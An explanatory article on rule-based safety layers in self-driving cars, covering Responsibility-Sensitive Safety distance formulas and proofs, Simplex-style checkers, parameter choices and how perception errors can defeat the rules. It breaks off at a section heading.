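# Rule-based safety layers in self-driving cars and their dependence on learned perception

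## The parts of a self-driving system and what a safety layer promises

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and programs that steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of a human driver. Its software usually combines ordinary code, in which engineers have written out what the car should do, with neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from large amounts of data. Learned perception is the part of the system that uses neural networks to turn data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) into a description of the car's surroundings.

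A safety layer is a component that checks, limits or replaces driving decisions according to explicit rules. Some sets of rules have a mathematical proof that a car obeying them will not cause a crash. The proof is about the actual scene around the car, but the safety layer applies the rules to the perception system's estimate of that scene. Where the two differ, the proof may no longer apply.

### One braking decision

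When a car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a van stopped in its lane, a modular driving system handles the van through a series of separate components, each working from the previous one's output. Autoware is a convenient example because it is open source and has full public documentation.

Conventional code reads the sensors and passes their data to perception. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists neural networks that detect vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles in lidar points and camera images. An older, hand-written method called clustering runs alongside them and groups neighbouring lidar points into objects without labelling them. A tracker, also hand-written, links detections of the same vehicle from one moment to the next and estimates its speed. If a detector briefly loses the vehicle, another routine keeps it in the scene. Perception also has to filter out grass, splashing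 water, vapour, newspapers and plastic bags, which can all show up in lidar data but should not count as obstacles.

Prediction estimates how each road user will move over the next few seconds, using either the lane map or a learned model. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed. Autoware's *Planning component design* describes a default planner made of written rules, one of which makes the car stop before an obstacle on its path. The planner outputs a trajectory, usually ten seconds long, with a target position and speed for every tenth of a second. Users can switch to a learned planner by changing one setting. The checks on the finished trajectory stay in place either way, because Autoware keeps them separate from the planning modules.

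The last part, control, is also hand-written. Autoware's *Control component design* describes standard feedback controllers for steering and speed, a gate that chooses between the normal command and an emergency command and limits sudden jumps, and lookup tables that convert a target deceleration into brake-pedal values.

If the planner fails to brake for the van, one of the last defences is a small safety layer, which Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* documents in detail. Ten times a second, the layer compares the distance to the nearest obstacle on the car's predicted path with the distance the car needs to stop safely. The formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Mobileye published in 2017. For a stationary obstacle, it adds the distance covered before braking starts, the braking distance and a margin. With the default values (a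 one-second delay, braking at 3 m/s² and a two-metre margin), a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 + 32 + 2 = 48 metres.

However, the same default settings extend the predicted path only 1.5 seconds ahead, or about 21 metres at 50 km/h. The check does not cover obstacles beyond that. The alarm for the van would therefore come at less than half the distance given by the formula, and the car would have to brake much harder than 3 m/s² to stop in time. Autoware lets the user choose the detection distance. A longer distance helps to avoid collisions but may also cause more needless emergency stops.

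The module can take its obstacles from perception's list of objects or directly from the lidar points. If it uses the lidar points, the check does not need a neural network, but it still needs filters to avoid braking for noise. It ignores any cluster that has fewer than ten points or no point higher than ten centimetres, so it can also ignore a real object lying flat on the road.

### Four kinds of perception error

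A miss is a real danger that the perception system fails to detect, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road. A ghost is a false detection, as when exhaust vapour on a cold morning registers as an obstacle and the car brakes in the middle of traffic. A wrong measurement gives a real object the wrong position or speed, for example by placing a motorcycle forty metres away when it is at thirty. A wrong meaning is an error in interpreting an object whose geometry is measured correctly. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, a small error in one module that can lead the planner to cause a collision.

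For a safety layer, the direction of an error often matters more than its type. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) separate errors that make a situation look less dangerous than it is from errors that make it look more dangerous. Under their scheme, a van perceived as too far away is grouped with missed objects, because the car may fail to brake. A van perceived as too close is grouped with ghost objects, because the car may brake unnecessarily and a driver following closely may run into it. Many errors have no effect, such as a ghost object in a neighbouring lane.

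A rule-based safety layer is less suited to handling perception errors about what something means, such as misreading a traffic light. A rule about following distance doesn't take the light's colour into account, so a car can satisfy it while driving through a red light.

### A simple checker for a complex driver

Autoware's emergency braking module is an example of Simplex, a much older design for control systems. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pioneered it, as Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues recount in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). A capable but unverified controller drives, while a much simpler component, which engineers can verify, monitors it and switches to a backup controller when the system nears danger. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels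 and two sets of brakes.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats the checker as a function that takes the system's current state and the main controller's proposed command, and returns the safe command closest to the proposal. Most of the time, it returns the proposal unchanged.

The checker has to act before a collision becomes unavoidable. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit it yet, but no command can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state in which the car is not touching the wall, from the smaller safe set, which contains only the states from which it can still stop in time. To prove that a car starting in the safe set never leaves it, one must show that the backup controller, here full braking, keeps the car in the set and that the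 checker lets through only commands that do the same.

Checking a path is also easier than finding one. Finding a quick, comfortable and legal way through a busy junction is a hard search problem, while confirming that a proposed path keeps clear of everything takes some geometry. *Certified Control* takes advantage of this by requiring a small monitor to approve the main controller's decisions. Because the monitor doesn't depend on how the controller works, verifying it gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers don't need to repeat the verification when they change the controller. This is a large advantage when the controller is learned and its makers keep retraining it.

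Hobbs and colleagues describe a success in aviation. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up. That system can look up the height of the ground in a stored terrain map, but a car has no stored map of where pedestrians are. The mathematics behind a safety layer assumes that the current state is known. In a car, that state is the perceived scene, so any errors in perception are also in the checker's input.

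A safety layer can depend less on learned perception if it has its own perception method. Bansal and colleagues build on a design whose safety layer uses a classical lidar algorithm. Under stated conditions, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle taller than a threshold that rises with distance. It cannot identify the obstacle, and the original design could respond only by bringing the car to a full stop.

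### The form of the guarantee

The guarantees that people prove for safety layers share one form:

> The car does not cause a crash if the perceived scene is accurate enough, other road users stay within assumed limits, and the brakes work.

No safety layer can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car with others on every side can do nothing to stop them from hitting it. They therefore aim for a car that never helps cause a crash and that makes up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

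The braking condition requires that the car can slow down at least as hard as the calculation assumes. This condition can fail just because of a setting. According to Autoware's documentation, the deceleration in its emergency-braking formula is not necessarily the one the vehicle applies. The limits on other road users include how hard the car in front may brake.

Accurate perception is the difficult condition to meet. Oboril and colleagues write that RSS can ensure safe operation "if the perception is error-free", but that even the best perception systems have inherent weaknesses. A safety proof can still hold with imperfect perception if the errors are bounded. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the analogy of a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the reading 5 miles per hour below the limit never speeds.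 A perception contract is a similar bound on perception errors.

The proofs can be very short. The checker that Bansal and colleagues describe first tests the learned system's proposed action. If that action fails, the checker requests a revised one and tests it, and if that also fails, it falls back on a safe action of its own. They prove that the result is safe in all three cases, using one step for each. The guarantee depends on three assumptions: the test never approves an unsafe action, a safe action always exists, and the safety layer is operating under the conditions it was designed for.

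Such a proof therefore establishes nothing by itself about a particular street on a particular evening. The obvious alternative is to drive a great deal and count crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at one per million hours. Showing that a machine matches this rate takes more than a million hours of driving, or 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour, and showing a rate a thousand times lower takes about 30 billion miles. A car that has one fatal crash per million hours on average still has about a 37 per cent chance of completing its first million hours without one.

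Mobileye's researchers also argue that any change to the planning software resets the count of test miles to zero. This is the most debatable step in their argument, since the earlier miles still provide some evidence of safety after a small change, though it is hard to say how much. The argument suits Mobileye, which sells driving systems and has a formal model to offer, but the arithmetic is sound.

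A conditional proof replaces that one unmanageable measurement with several smaller ones. Engineers can test brakes on a track, collect data on how sharply people brake, and compare the perception system's output with what was actually on the road. After a crash, they can investigate which condition failed.

### Open loop and closed loop

Testing the condition about perception is complicated because the car's actions affect what it perceives next. Open-loop tests leave out this effect. Engineers replay recorded sensor data and compare the system's output with the right answer or with what a human driver did. Closed-loop tests, on a road or in a simulator, include it. For example, if perception reports the stopped van half a second late, the car is by then seven metres closer, so the van looks different to the camera and the next detection may change too.

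Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that engineers can validate sensing offline, against large recorded data sets, but must test planning in live traffic because other drivers react to the car. They concede that the car's actions may also change what its sensors see, and suggest that artificially varying the recorded data, known as data augmentation, can get round the problem. The case for testing perception separately depends on this suggestion, which they make only in a footnote.

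The weakness of open-loop tests is well known for planners. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, observe that comparing planned paths with recorded human ones takes few resources and is repeatable, but cannot measure whether a system recovers from its own mistakes. It can also reward a system for relying on the car's current motion and making little use of the cameras. Closed-loop simulation measures recovery, but it is uncertain how closely the simulator resembles the road. The same issue applies to checkers, since an intervention alters everything that follows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points to tests that record simulated drives and then run them again with the safety monitor switched on, because the intervention may change or prevent the accident.

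### End-to-end models

An end-to-end model is a driving system that its developers train as a whole, from sensor data to a planned path or controls. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a small neural network from 1989 that steered a vehicle using a camera image and laser range data. Today's models are far larger and need not be a single opaque block. Guan and colleagues note that many still identify objects, lanes and maps as intermediate steps, but training optimizes all of these steps for the final driving plan.

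End-to-end learning is appealing partly because modular interfaces lose information. A perception module typically passes on a box and a label, and the label "pedestrian" doesn't show that the person is looking at a phone. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) stress another reason, which is that there are practically endless rare situations for which nobody can write rules in advance. They see end-to-end learning becoming a dominant commercial strategy. However, when such a model drives badly, its developers may struggle to find out why.

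A modular system normally produces a perceived scene that the safety rules can use. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes a single learned driving network that has no traffic-light or lane detection and produces a trajectory from numerical features inside the network. A checker can examine a trajectory from any source, but to determine whether it would hit a van ahead, the checker needs the van's position. The designers therefore have to supply a perceived scene another way, such as by running a separate perception system alongside the model.

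## Writing driving rules that can be proved safe

Proving that a car drives safely requires a definition of safe driving that a computer can calculate. Traffic law provides only part of one. It is exact about speed limits and stop lines, but for much else it relies on the duty of care, the tort law principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a mathematical interpretation of that duty.

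They wanted the interpretation to match how people understand the law and to work on a busy road. A car that is never allowed to make another driver slow down, for instance, could wait forever to change lanes. They also wanted engineers to be able to verify that a car complies without having to work out whether a harmless-looking manoeuvre might lead to a crash much later.

RSS begins with five common-sense rules:

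1. Stay far enough back that you never run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and never force it.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any crash you can, as long as doing so does not cause another.

Most of the work in writing such rules is replacing words such as "recklessly" and "careful" with distances, speeds and accelerations. The proofs assume that the perceived scene is correct, and the paper treats sensing errors separately.

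### The safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. The front car may brake hard at any moment. The rear car needs some time to respond, may even be accelerating when the braking starts, and then brakes more gently than the car in front. The safe distance is the gap that is just long enough in this worst case:

> d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ (rho), and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. If the formula gives a negative result, the safe distance is zero.

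Take two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of at most 2 m/s², braking by the rear car of at least 4 m/s² and braking by the front car of at most 8 m/s²:

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Distance the rear car covers at its current speed while responding | 12.5 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance if it is accelerating at the time | 0.25 m |
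| (v + aρ)² / 2b | Its braking distance, from 26 m/s | 84.5 m |
| − u² / 2B | Braking distance of the front car | −39.1 m |
| d | Safe distance | 58.2 m |

The rear car needs about 97 metres to stop and the front car about 39, so the gap must be at least 58.2 metres, or 2.3 seconds of driving at this speed. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) uses the same two braking values and acceleration in an example taken from a study of how people follow other cars. The response time in that example is 0.3 seconds, which would shorten the required gap to 50.4 metres.

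RSS defines a situation as dangerous when the gap is shorter than d. Even a gap of 57 metres would count, though most drivers would feel quite comfortable with it. In a dangerous situation, the rear car must follow a rule called the proper response. For up to ρ seconds, it may do anything that keeps its acceleration below a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it must not move off. The front car must not brake harder than B.

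Two cars heading towards each other in the same lane both have to brake, so the safe distance between them is the sum of their stopping distances. With the same figures, that is 194.5 metres. RSS lets the rule-writer require harder braking from the car on the wrong side of the road.

### Why the rule prevents a crash

The first part of the proof shows that the distance is long enough for one emergency. It only needs to check the gap at two instants, at the start and when both cars have stopped, because the gap is smallest at one of them. If the cars ever have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. There is a gap at the start by assumption, and the formula guarantees one at the end. This argument requires b, the braking assumed for the rear car, to be smaller than B, the braking assumed for the front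 car.

The second part extends the result to a whole journey by induction, a method that proves a first case and then shows that each case implies the next. The proof divides the journey into stretches, each beginning when the situation is not dangerous. The first begins when the car sets off, which it may do only with a safe gap. If the car has reached the start of a later stretch without a crash and the gap stays safe from then on, there can be no crash, because the gap between two cars must become unsafe before they touch.

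Otherwise there is a first moment when the gap falls to the safe distance. The car then begins the proper response, and because it has exactly the room that the formula calculated, it cannot hit the front car while responding. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and a stopped car waits for a safe gap before moving off. In both cases a new stretch begins and the same argument applies, so no stretch of the journey contains a crash.

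A safety layer's checker therefore never has to compute further ahead than one braking manoeuvre. It needs the current positions and speeds and a few fixed parameters.

When there are several other cars on the road, RSS handles each one separately. Each nearby car sets an upper limit on the checked car's acceleration, and staying within the lowest limit satisfies them all. With twenty cars nearby, the checker does twenty small calculations and doesn't have to consider how all the cars might move together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call these star-shape calculations, after the lines running from one car to each of the others.

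The method works only if the obligations never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind, a car with a tailgater behind it and a braking lorry in front would have to accelerate and brake at once. RSS avoids this by requiring only the rear car to respond. It also defines each response relative to the car's own lane or route, because an instruction to move away from one car could send it into another.

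Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, found an undesirable consequence of this design when they translated part of RSS into deontic logic, a formal logic of obligations and permissions. A car that keeps braking for no good reason may cause the driver behind to do the same, until a third car runs into the second. The first car can pass all its pairwise checks and still have contributed to the crash. Their logic counts a car as causing a crash if it could have refrained from contributing and chose not to, and they conclude that RSS permits this. The objection is sound for ordinary traffic, where many people drive too close, but it is limited to such cases because a third car that kept its RSS distance would have stopped in time.

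### Side by side, at junctions and out of sight

RSS calculates the safe sideways distance between cars in neighbouring lanes in much the same way. It assumes that both cars drift towards each other as sharply as the set limits allow during the response time, then both correct the drift, and it requires a small margin to remain between them. Two cars can collide only if they are close both lengthwise and sideways, so a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short.

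The proper response depends on which distance became too short last. Cars driving side by side on a motorway are always too close lengthwise, which is harmless while they stay in their lanes. If one drifts towards the other, it must stop drifting. A car that moves across when the lengthwise gap is too short has broken its obligation, which gives "reckless" in the second rule an exact meaning.

At junctions, one route has priority over the other. A car on the priority route may drive normally as long as the other car can still stop before entering. Traffic lights fit the same scheme because a green light gives a route priority. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough room to do so.

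RSS applies the same method to pedestrians, with different parameters. If someone standing in a residential street is assumed to respond in 0.5 seconds and to accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², they could move 50 centimetres before stopping. The car must therefore be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them. For a person running at 10 km/h, the paper gives roughly 15 metres, although the formula gives only about 5 with the same parameters.

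Under the pedestrian rules, too, a car that never causes a crash can still hit someone. If a person waiting at a red light steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car may hit them and still have complied with RSS. The fifth rule partly addresses this by requiring the car to brake, swerve or do both when another road user fails to respond properly, if doing so would avoid a crash. The manoeuvre must begin within the limits set by the car's ordinary obligations to everyone else, so that avoiding one crash does not lead to another.

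Hidden road users are harder to write rules for. A driver pulling out of a side road beside a tall building cannot rule out that a car hidden by the building is approaching at enormous speed, and a rule that required allowing for any speed would never let the driver pull out. RSS therefore lets a car assume that hidden road users stay below some speed, which depends on the place and on who has priority. The car has to approach slowly enough to respond properly to anyone within that limit. The paper treats a child behind a parked car in the same way, and lets the self-driving car assume that the child won't suddenly run into its path. Whoever sets the parameters should reconsider that assumption for streets with many children.

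On motorways, drivers often follow more closely than their stopping distance, which is 45 metres for a car braking at 10 m/s² from 30 m/s. They rely on the car in front not to stop dead. RSS permits this by letting a car assume that the one ahead is keeping its own safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, the follower may crash into that vehicle without having broken any rule. The driver who swerved did break a rule but wasn't in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that responsibility for such a crash may be unclear. Their broader theorem is that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules, including the ones about hidden areas.

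### Proofs checked by machine

Proofs written by hand can contain gaps, and those for RSS rest on many cases and definitions. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, therefore rebuilt the lengthwise rules in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems that combine computer decisions with continuous physical motion. In their model, a car at a safe distance may choose any acceleration within its limits, and a car that is too close must carry out the proper response. They proved that cars in this model cannot collide, whether they are travelling in the same direction or towards each other. Because the model leaves the choice of acceleration open, the result covers every controller that stays within the limits.

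The proof for following cars depends on an invariant, a fact that stays true throughout the drive. At every moment, if the rear car braked at b from then on and the front car braked at B, the rear car would come to rest no farther along the road than the front car. This invariant also summarizes what the safety layer has to preserve.

Strauss and Mitsch also proved that these distances are the shortest possible. With any shorter gap, some behaviour within the assumed limits ends in a crash. A builder who wants a gap shorter than 58.2 metres therefore has to change a parameter and defend the new value.

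They then showed that a specific controller stays within the limits of the general model and translated it into Python by a method they proved preserves safety, assuming for simplicity that the computer's rounded numbers behave like exact ones. The model also yields a monitor, which compares what the car does with what the proof allows. In a simulation with a deliberately faulty controller, the monitor raised an alarm at the step where the rear car kept accelerating instead of beginning its proper response. Braking at the alarm would have prevented the crash that followed. The sideways rules remained future work in 2023. They are harder because a car can reverse its sideways motion without coming to rest in between, which it cannot do lengthwise.

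Hasuo precisely defines an RSS rule as a condition paired with a proper response. A computer must be able to check the condition using only current values. Whenever the condition holds, carrying out the response from that moment must not lead to a collision. The response must also respect the five common-sense rules, because other road users plan on the assumption that it will. Each car thus assumes responsible behaviour from the others and guarantees it in return, as in a contract.

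Hasuo notes that the pair fits the Simplex design: the switching component checks the conditions, and the backup controller carries out the responses.

One can also write such a rule in a program logic, a notation for proving things about software. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a logic called dFHL, whose statements have four parts. Each statement means that if the program α starts when condition A is true, it finishes with B true, and S holds the whole time. For RSS, A is the safety condition, α the proper response and S the absence of collisions. B can be a goal, such as standing at a chosen place on the hard shoulder. The original RSS rules have no such goal, so a car that obeys them may end up stopped in a live lane.

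Two statements join when the first ends in the condition that the second starts from. Researchers can therefore split a complicated manoeuvre, such as pulling over, into simple parts and prove each one. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the same technique to intersections.

This work covers one driving scenario at a time, and there are a great many scenarios. Hasuo expects the set of rules to grow steadily, since a proved rule stays proved. Until the rules cover every scenario, a safety layer protects the car only in those that have a rule, and the main controller handles the rest without that protection. Judging a claim that a car "is RSS-compliant" therefore requires knowing which scenarios the rules cover.

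### Choosing the parameters

The theorems hold for any values of the parameters, so they give no help in choosing them. The choice matters a great deal, as the example shows when only the assumption about the front car's braking changes:

| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Safe distance at 25 m/s | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 45.2 m | 1.8 s |
| 8 m/s² | 58.2 m | 2.3 s |
| 10 m/s² | 66.0 m | 2.6 s |
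| Stops instantly | 97.3 m | 3.9 s |

Assuming that the car in front can brake harder makes the proof cover more of what could really happen, but the self-driving car then drives more cautiously. In the last row, it assumes that every vehicle ahead could stop instantly. A low value lets the car fit into traffic, but the proof no longer applies if the driver ahead brakes harder than assumed. The rear car cannot determine what brakes the car in front has.

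The other parameters involve similar trade-offs. Assuming that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 cuts the safe distance from 58.2 to 30 metres, but it makes every proper response an unpleasantly hard stop and raises the chance that the car can't brake that hard on a wet road. Hasuo describes this parameter as the most braking that is still comfortable, while other descriptions of RSS define it as the least braking the car is capable of. A builder should be clear about which is meant, because the proof holds only if the car can always brake at the chosen rate.

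Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should settle the values, because they set out what one driver may expect of another. Regulators have done so only in some cases. IEEE (2022), the engineering association whose standards body works on the subject, cited just two precedents in a January overview. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classes braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. German rules allow an automated car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which corresponds to the third row of the table.

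IEEE published its own standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. It lists common scenarios, such as following a vehicle, passing a cyclist or approaching a junction with a blocked view, and states which aspects of other people's behaviour a safety model must make assumptions about in each. When a car follows another, for example, the model has to assume some maximum braking by the vehicle in front. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the assumptions cover speed, changes of direction and response time. The behaviour has to be reasonably foreseeable, which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

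The standard gives these limits as symbols and leaves the numbers to the developer. There is some reason for this, because measured pedestrian speeds vary widely. IEEE's review of research on pedestrians found average speeds at crossings of roughly 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for a jaywalker in one study, and 12.4 m/s for a runner in others, about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. Cars that allowed for a pedestrian running that fast from behind every parked van would be too slow to be practical in a city. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to derive their own numerical bounds, and a companion document, IEEE 3321, advises developers on how to choose and justify such values.

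IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the working group's web page, states that perception and prediction errors are outside the standard's scope and that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A company that cites IEEE 2846 has shown that it considered the right assumptions, but not that they are true or that its car acts on them correctly. According to IEEE (2026), an amendment approved by May 2026 adds scenarios and kinds of road user. The eight companies with a vote in the group then included Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but not Mobileye, whose researchers had called for agreed values.

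### Ice, hills and worn brakes

The formula's braking terms can be wrong even when every road user's position is known perfectly. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the physics behind those terms. Its criticism is friendly, since Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the research and employed Weast.

Tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake. The maximum braking force is the force pressing the car onto the road multiplied by the coefficient of friction, which measures the grip between tyre and road. A downhill slope slightly reduces the pressing force and, more importantly, causes gravity to pull the car forward. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, which is plausible on a wet road, a car can brake at about 4.9 m/s² on the flat but only about 3.9 m/s² on a 10 per cent descent. The worked example assumes 4 m/s², so its guarantee would not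 hold on that descent. Bends also reduce the available braking, because grip used to turn the car cannot be used to slow it.

The car's condition also varies. Brakes weaken when they overheat or get soaked in a puddle, and tyre treads wear down. The front car may brake harder than expected. Some tyres have a friction coefficient above 1, so no proof can rule out very hard braking without limiting which tyres people may fit. Grip can differ even between two cars on the same road. On a snowy day, the leader may brake on a cleared wheel track while the follower, a little to one side, is on ice.

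Koopman and colleagues calculated how this affects the safe distance at 25 m/s, again with a response time of 0.5 seconds. They expressed braking as a fraction of g, gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²). When the rear car can brake at between 0.6 and 1 g and the front car at between 0.7 and 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 to 0.1 g, the safe distance is 695 metres. A single value that is safe everywhere would therefore keep cars more than half a kilometre apart even on dry roads.

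They also found a case in which the formula gives too short a distance, because it compares only the places where the two cars stop. If the rear car has better brakes, it can hit the front car before either stops, even when its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 6 m/s², with the other values as before. The formula gives 2.9 metres. But by the time both cars have slowed to 10 m/s, the rear car has gained 5 metres on the front one, so it would have hit it if it had started with a 3-metre gap. Koopman and colleagues correct this by also calculating the distance the rear car gains by the time the speeds match, and using the larger of the two results.

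This problem doesn't affect the original theorem, because its proof requires the rear car's assumed braking to be weaker than the front car's. Strauss and Mitsch's model includes the same requirement in its starting conditions. But a programmer could run into the problem by copying the formula without this requirement and then entering a high braking value because the car has excellent brakes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly anticipated the point about road conditions, noting that the parameters can take different values on wet, icy or snowy roads, but this leaves open how the car would know which kind of road it is on. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to drive, into many small regions called micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another might cover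 any hill that may have ice on it. Within each region the parameters have fixed bounds, so engineers can prove the rules safe for those bounds and test the worst case on a track. The car switches between regions as conditions change. It might switch to the region for icy roads before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing, even if its sensors have found no ice.

They considered feeding probability distributions through the RSS formulas instead, but rejected this because the result would no longer be a proof. Their scheme keeps the proof intact and confines the uncertainty to whether the car has selected the right region. They admit that this can look like shuffling the uncertainty around, and they left the mathematics of switching to future work. Still, engineers can measure the remaining problem by counting how often a car that has selected "dry and flat" is on a road that is neither.

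### Ranking the rules

RSS classifies driving as safe or unsafe and provides little guidance when a car cannot satisfy every rule that applies to it. If a fallen tree blocks the lane and a solid line forbids crossing to the other side, a strict checker can only keep the car where it is. Rulebooks, an approach that engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy published in 2019, address this by ranking the rules. Each rule scores a possible trajectory by how badly the trajectory breaks it. The planner compares trajectories on the most important rules first and considers lower rules only when trajectories tie on the higher ones. Avoiding a collision ranks above staying behind the line, so the car may cross the line when the other lane is empty.

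This makes rulebooks better suited to the whole of driving, including traffic law, courtesy and comfort. They also let people inspect and dispute the designers' priorities. But ranking only finds the least bad of the available trajectories, and all of them may end in a crash by the time the planner compares them. Under its assumptions, RSS prevents this by making the car keep enough distance beforehand. A designer could combine the two by putting an RSS distance rule at the top of a rulebook, provided that no lower rule can override it.

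## Finding which perception errors defeat the rules and how rare they must be

The safe-distance rule uses a few measurements to classify the gap as long enough or too short. A perception error defeats the rule when it causes a gap that is too short to be classified as long enough. The closer the true gap is to the limit, the smaller the error that can do this, so even a large error may change nothing when the gap is far from the limit.

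### Errors that reverse the answer

In the worked example, both cars travel at 25 m/s and the formula requires a gap of 58.2 metres. Suppose the true gap is 55 metres, so the rear car should begin its proper response. Three different perception errors would each prevent that:

| What perception reports | Reported gap | Required gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true scene | 55.0 m | 58.2 m | Too close, so the car responds |
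| Distance 10 per cent too long | 60.5 m | 58.2 m | Passes |
| Front car 2 m/s too fast | 55.0 m | 51.7 m | Passes |
| No front car | None | None | Nothing to check |

Overestimating the front car's speed shortens the required gap, because a faster car needs more distance to stop. In this case, its stopping distance in the formula is 45.6 metres instead of 39.1, and an error of just over 1 m/s would be enough to defeat the check. Errors in the other direction cause needless braking. If the true gap is 60 metres and perception underestimates it by 5 per cent, the check uses 57 metres and fails.

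Some of these errors are more dangerous than others. A car whose perception always overestimates distances by 10 per cent lets the true gap shrink to 52.9 metres before it responds. In the worst case that RSS allows for, this is 5.3 metres less than it needs to stop, and it hits the stationary front car at about 23 km/h. But braking at 4.3 m/s² instead of 4 would prevent the crash, and most cars can brake much harder than that on a dry road. Spare braking capacity therefore compensates for a good deal of measurement error, but it does not help when perception misses the front car, because nothing triggers the braking.

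Position errors that look harmless individually can produce a wrong speed estimate. If perception updates ten times a second and calculates speed from successive positions, a position error that grows by 20 centimetres with each update creates a speed error of 2 m/s. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception components, describes how repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle can distort its estimated speed and lead the car into a hazardous left turn. Sensors that measure speed directly, such as radar, provide a separate check on these estimates.

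Sideways errors can reverse a decision at much longer range. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane and there is no room to change lanes, the car must immediately start braking at 3 m/s² or more. If the vehicle is at the side of the road, the car does not need to do this. The two positions are five metres apart, so an error of 3.3 per cent of the distance reverses the decision.

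An error three times as large along the road would matter much less. If the vehicle were really at 135 metres instead of 150, the car would need to brake at 3.3 m/s² instead of 3. The paper therefore measures lengthwise errors as a proportion of the distance and sideways errors in lane widths. In a 3.5-metre lane, the 5-metre sideways error is 1.4 lane widths, which is clearly serious. Demanding the same absolute accuracy at every distance would not work, since reasonably priced sensors cannot locate a vehicle to within 10 centimetres at 150 metres.

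### Why average scores hide such errors

Developers commonly score a detector by the share of labelled objects it finds and the share of its detections that are real. These measures give a parked car in a side street the same weight as a van directly ahead. If one detector misses 100 of 1,000 vehicles, all parked out of the way, and another misses only 10, including the van, the second scores better even though its error can cause a crash.

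Oboril and colleagues instead count the errors that change the safety decision. For a car following another, an error that hides a danger has to satisfy:

> perceived gap > RSS safe distance > true gap

The 10 per cent error above qualifies because the perceived gap (60.5 metres) is longer than the safe distance (58.2 metres) and the true gap (55 metres) is shorter. A missed car also qualifies if the true gap is too short, because they treat its perceived gap as infinite. If the true gap were 80 metres, neither error would count.

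Averages also hide how long errors last, which matters for safety. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, Weast (2020) argues that a sensor that identifies an object in 59 frames out of 60 has not failed if the lapse has no effect on safety. Missing a slower car 100 metres ahead for a tenth of a second makes no noticeable difference to the drive, but missing it for five seconds could be fatal. A detector that loses a car for 500 frames in a row gets the same score as one that loses it for five frames on a hundred occasions. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their error count has this weakness.

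### Misses, ghosts and "probably approximately correct" sensing

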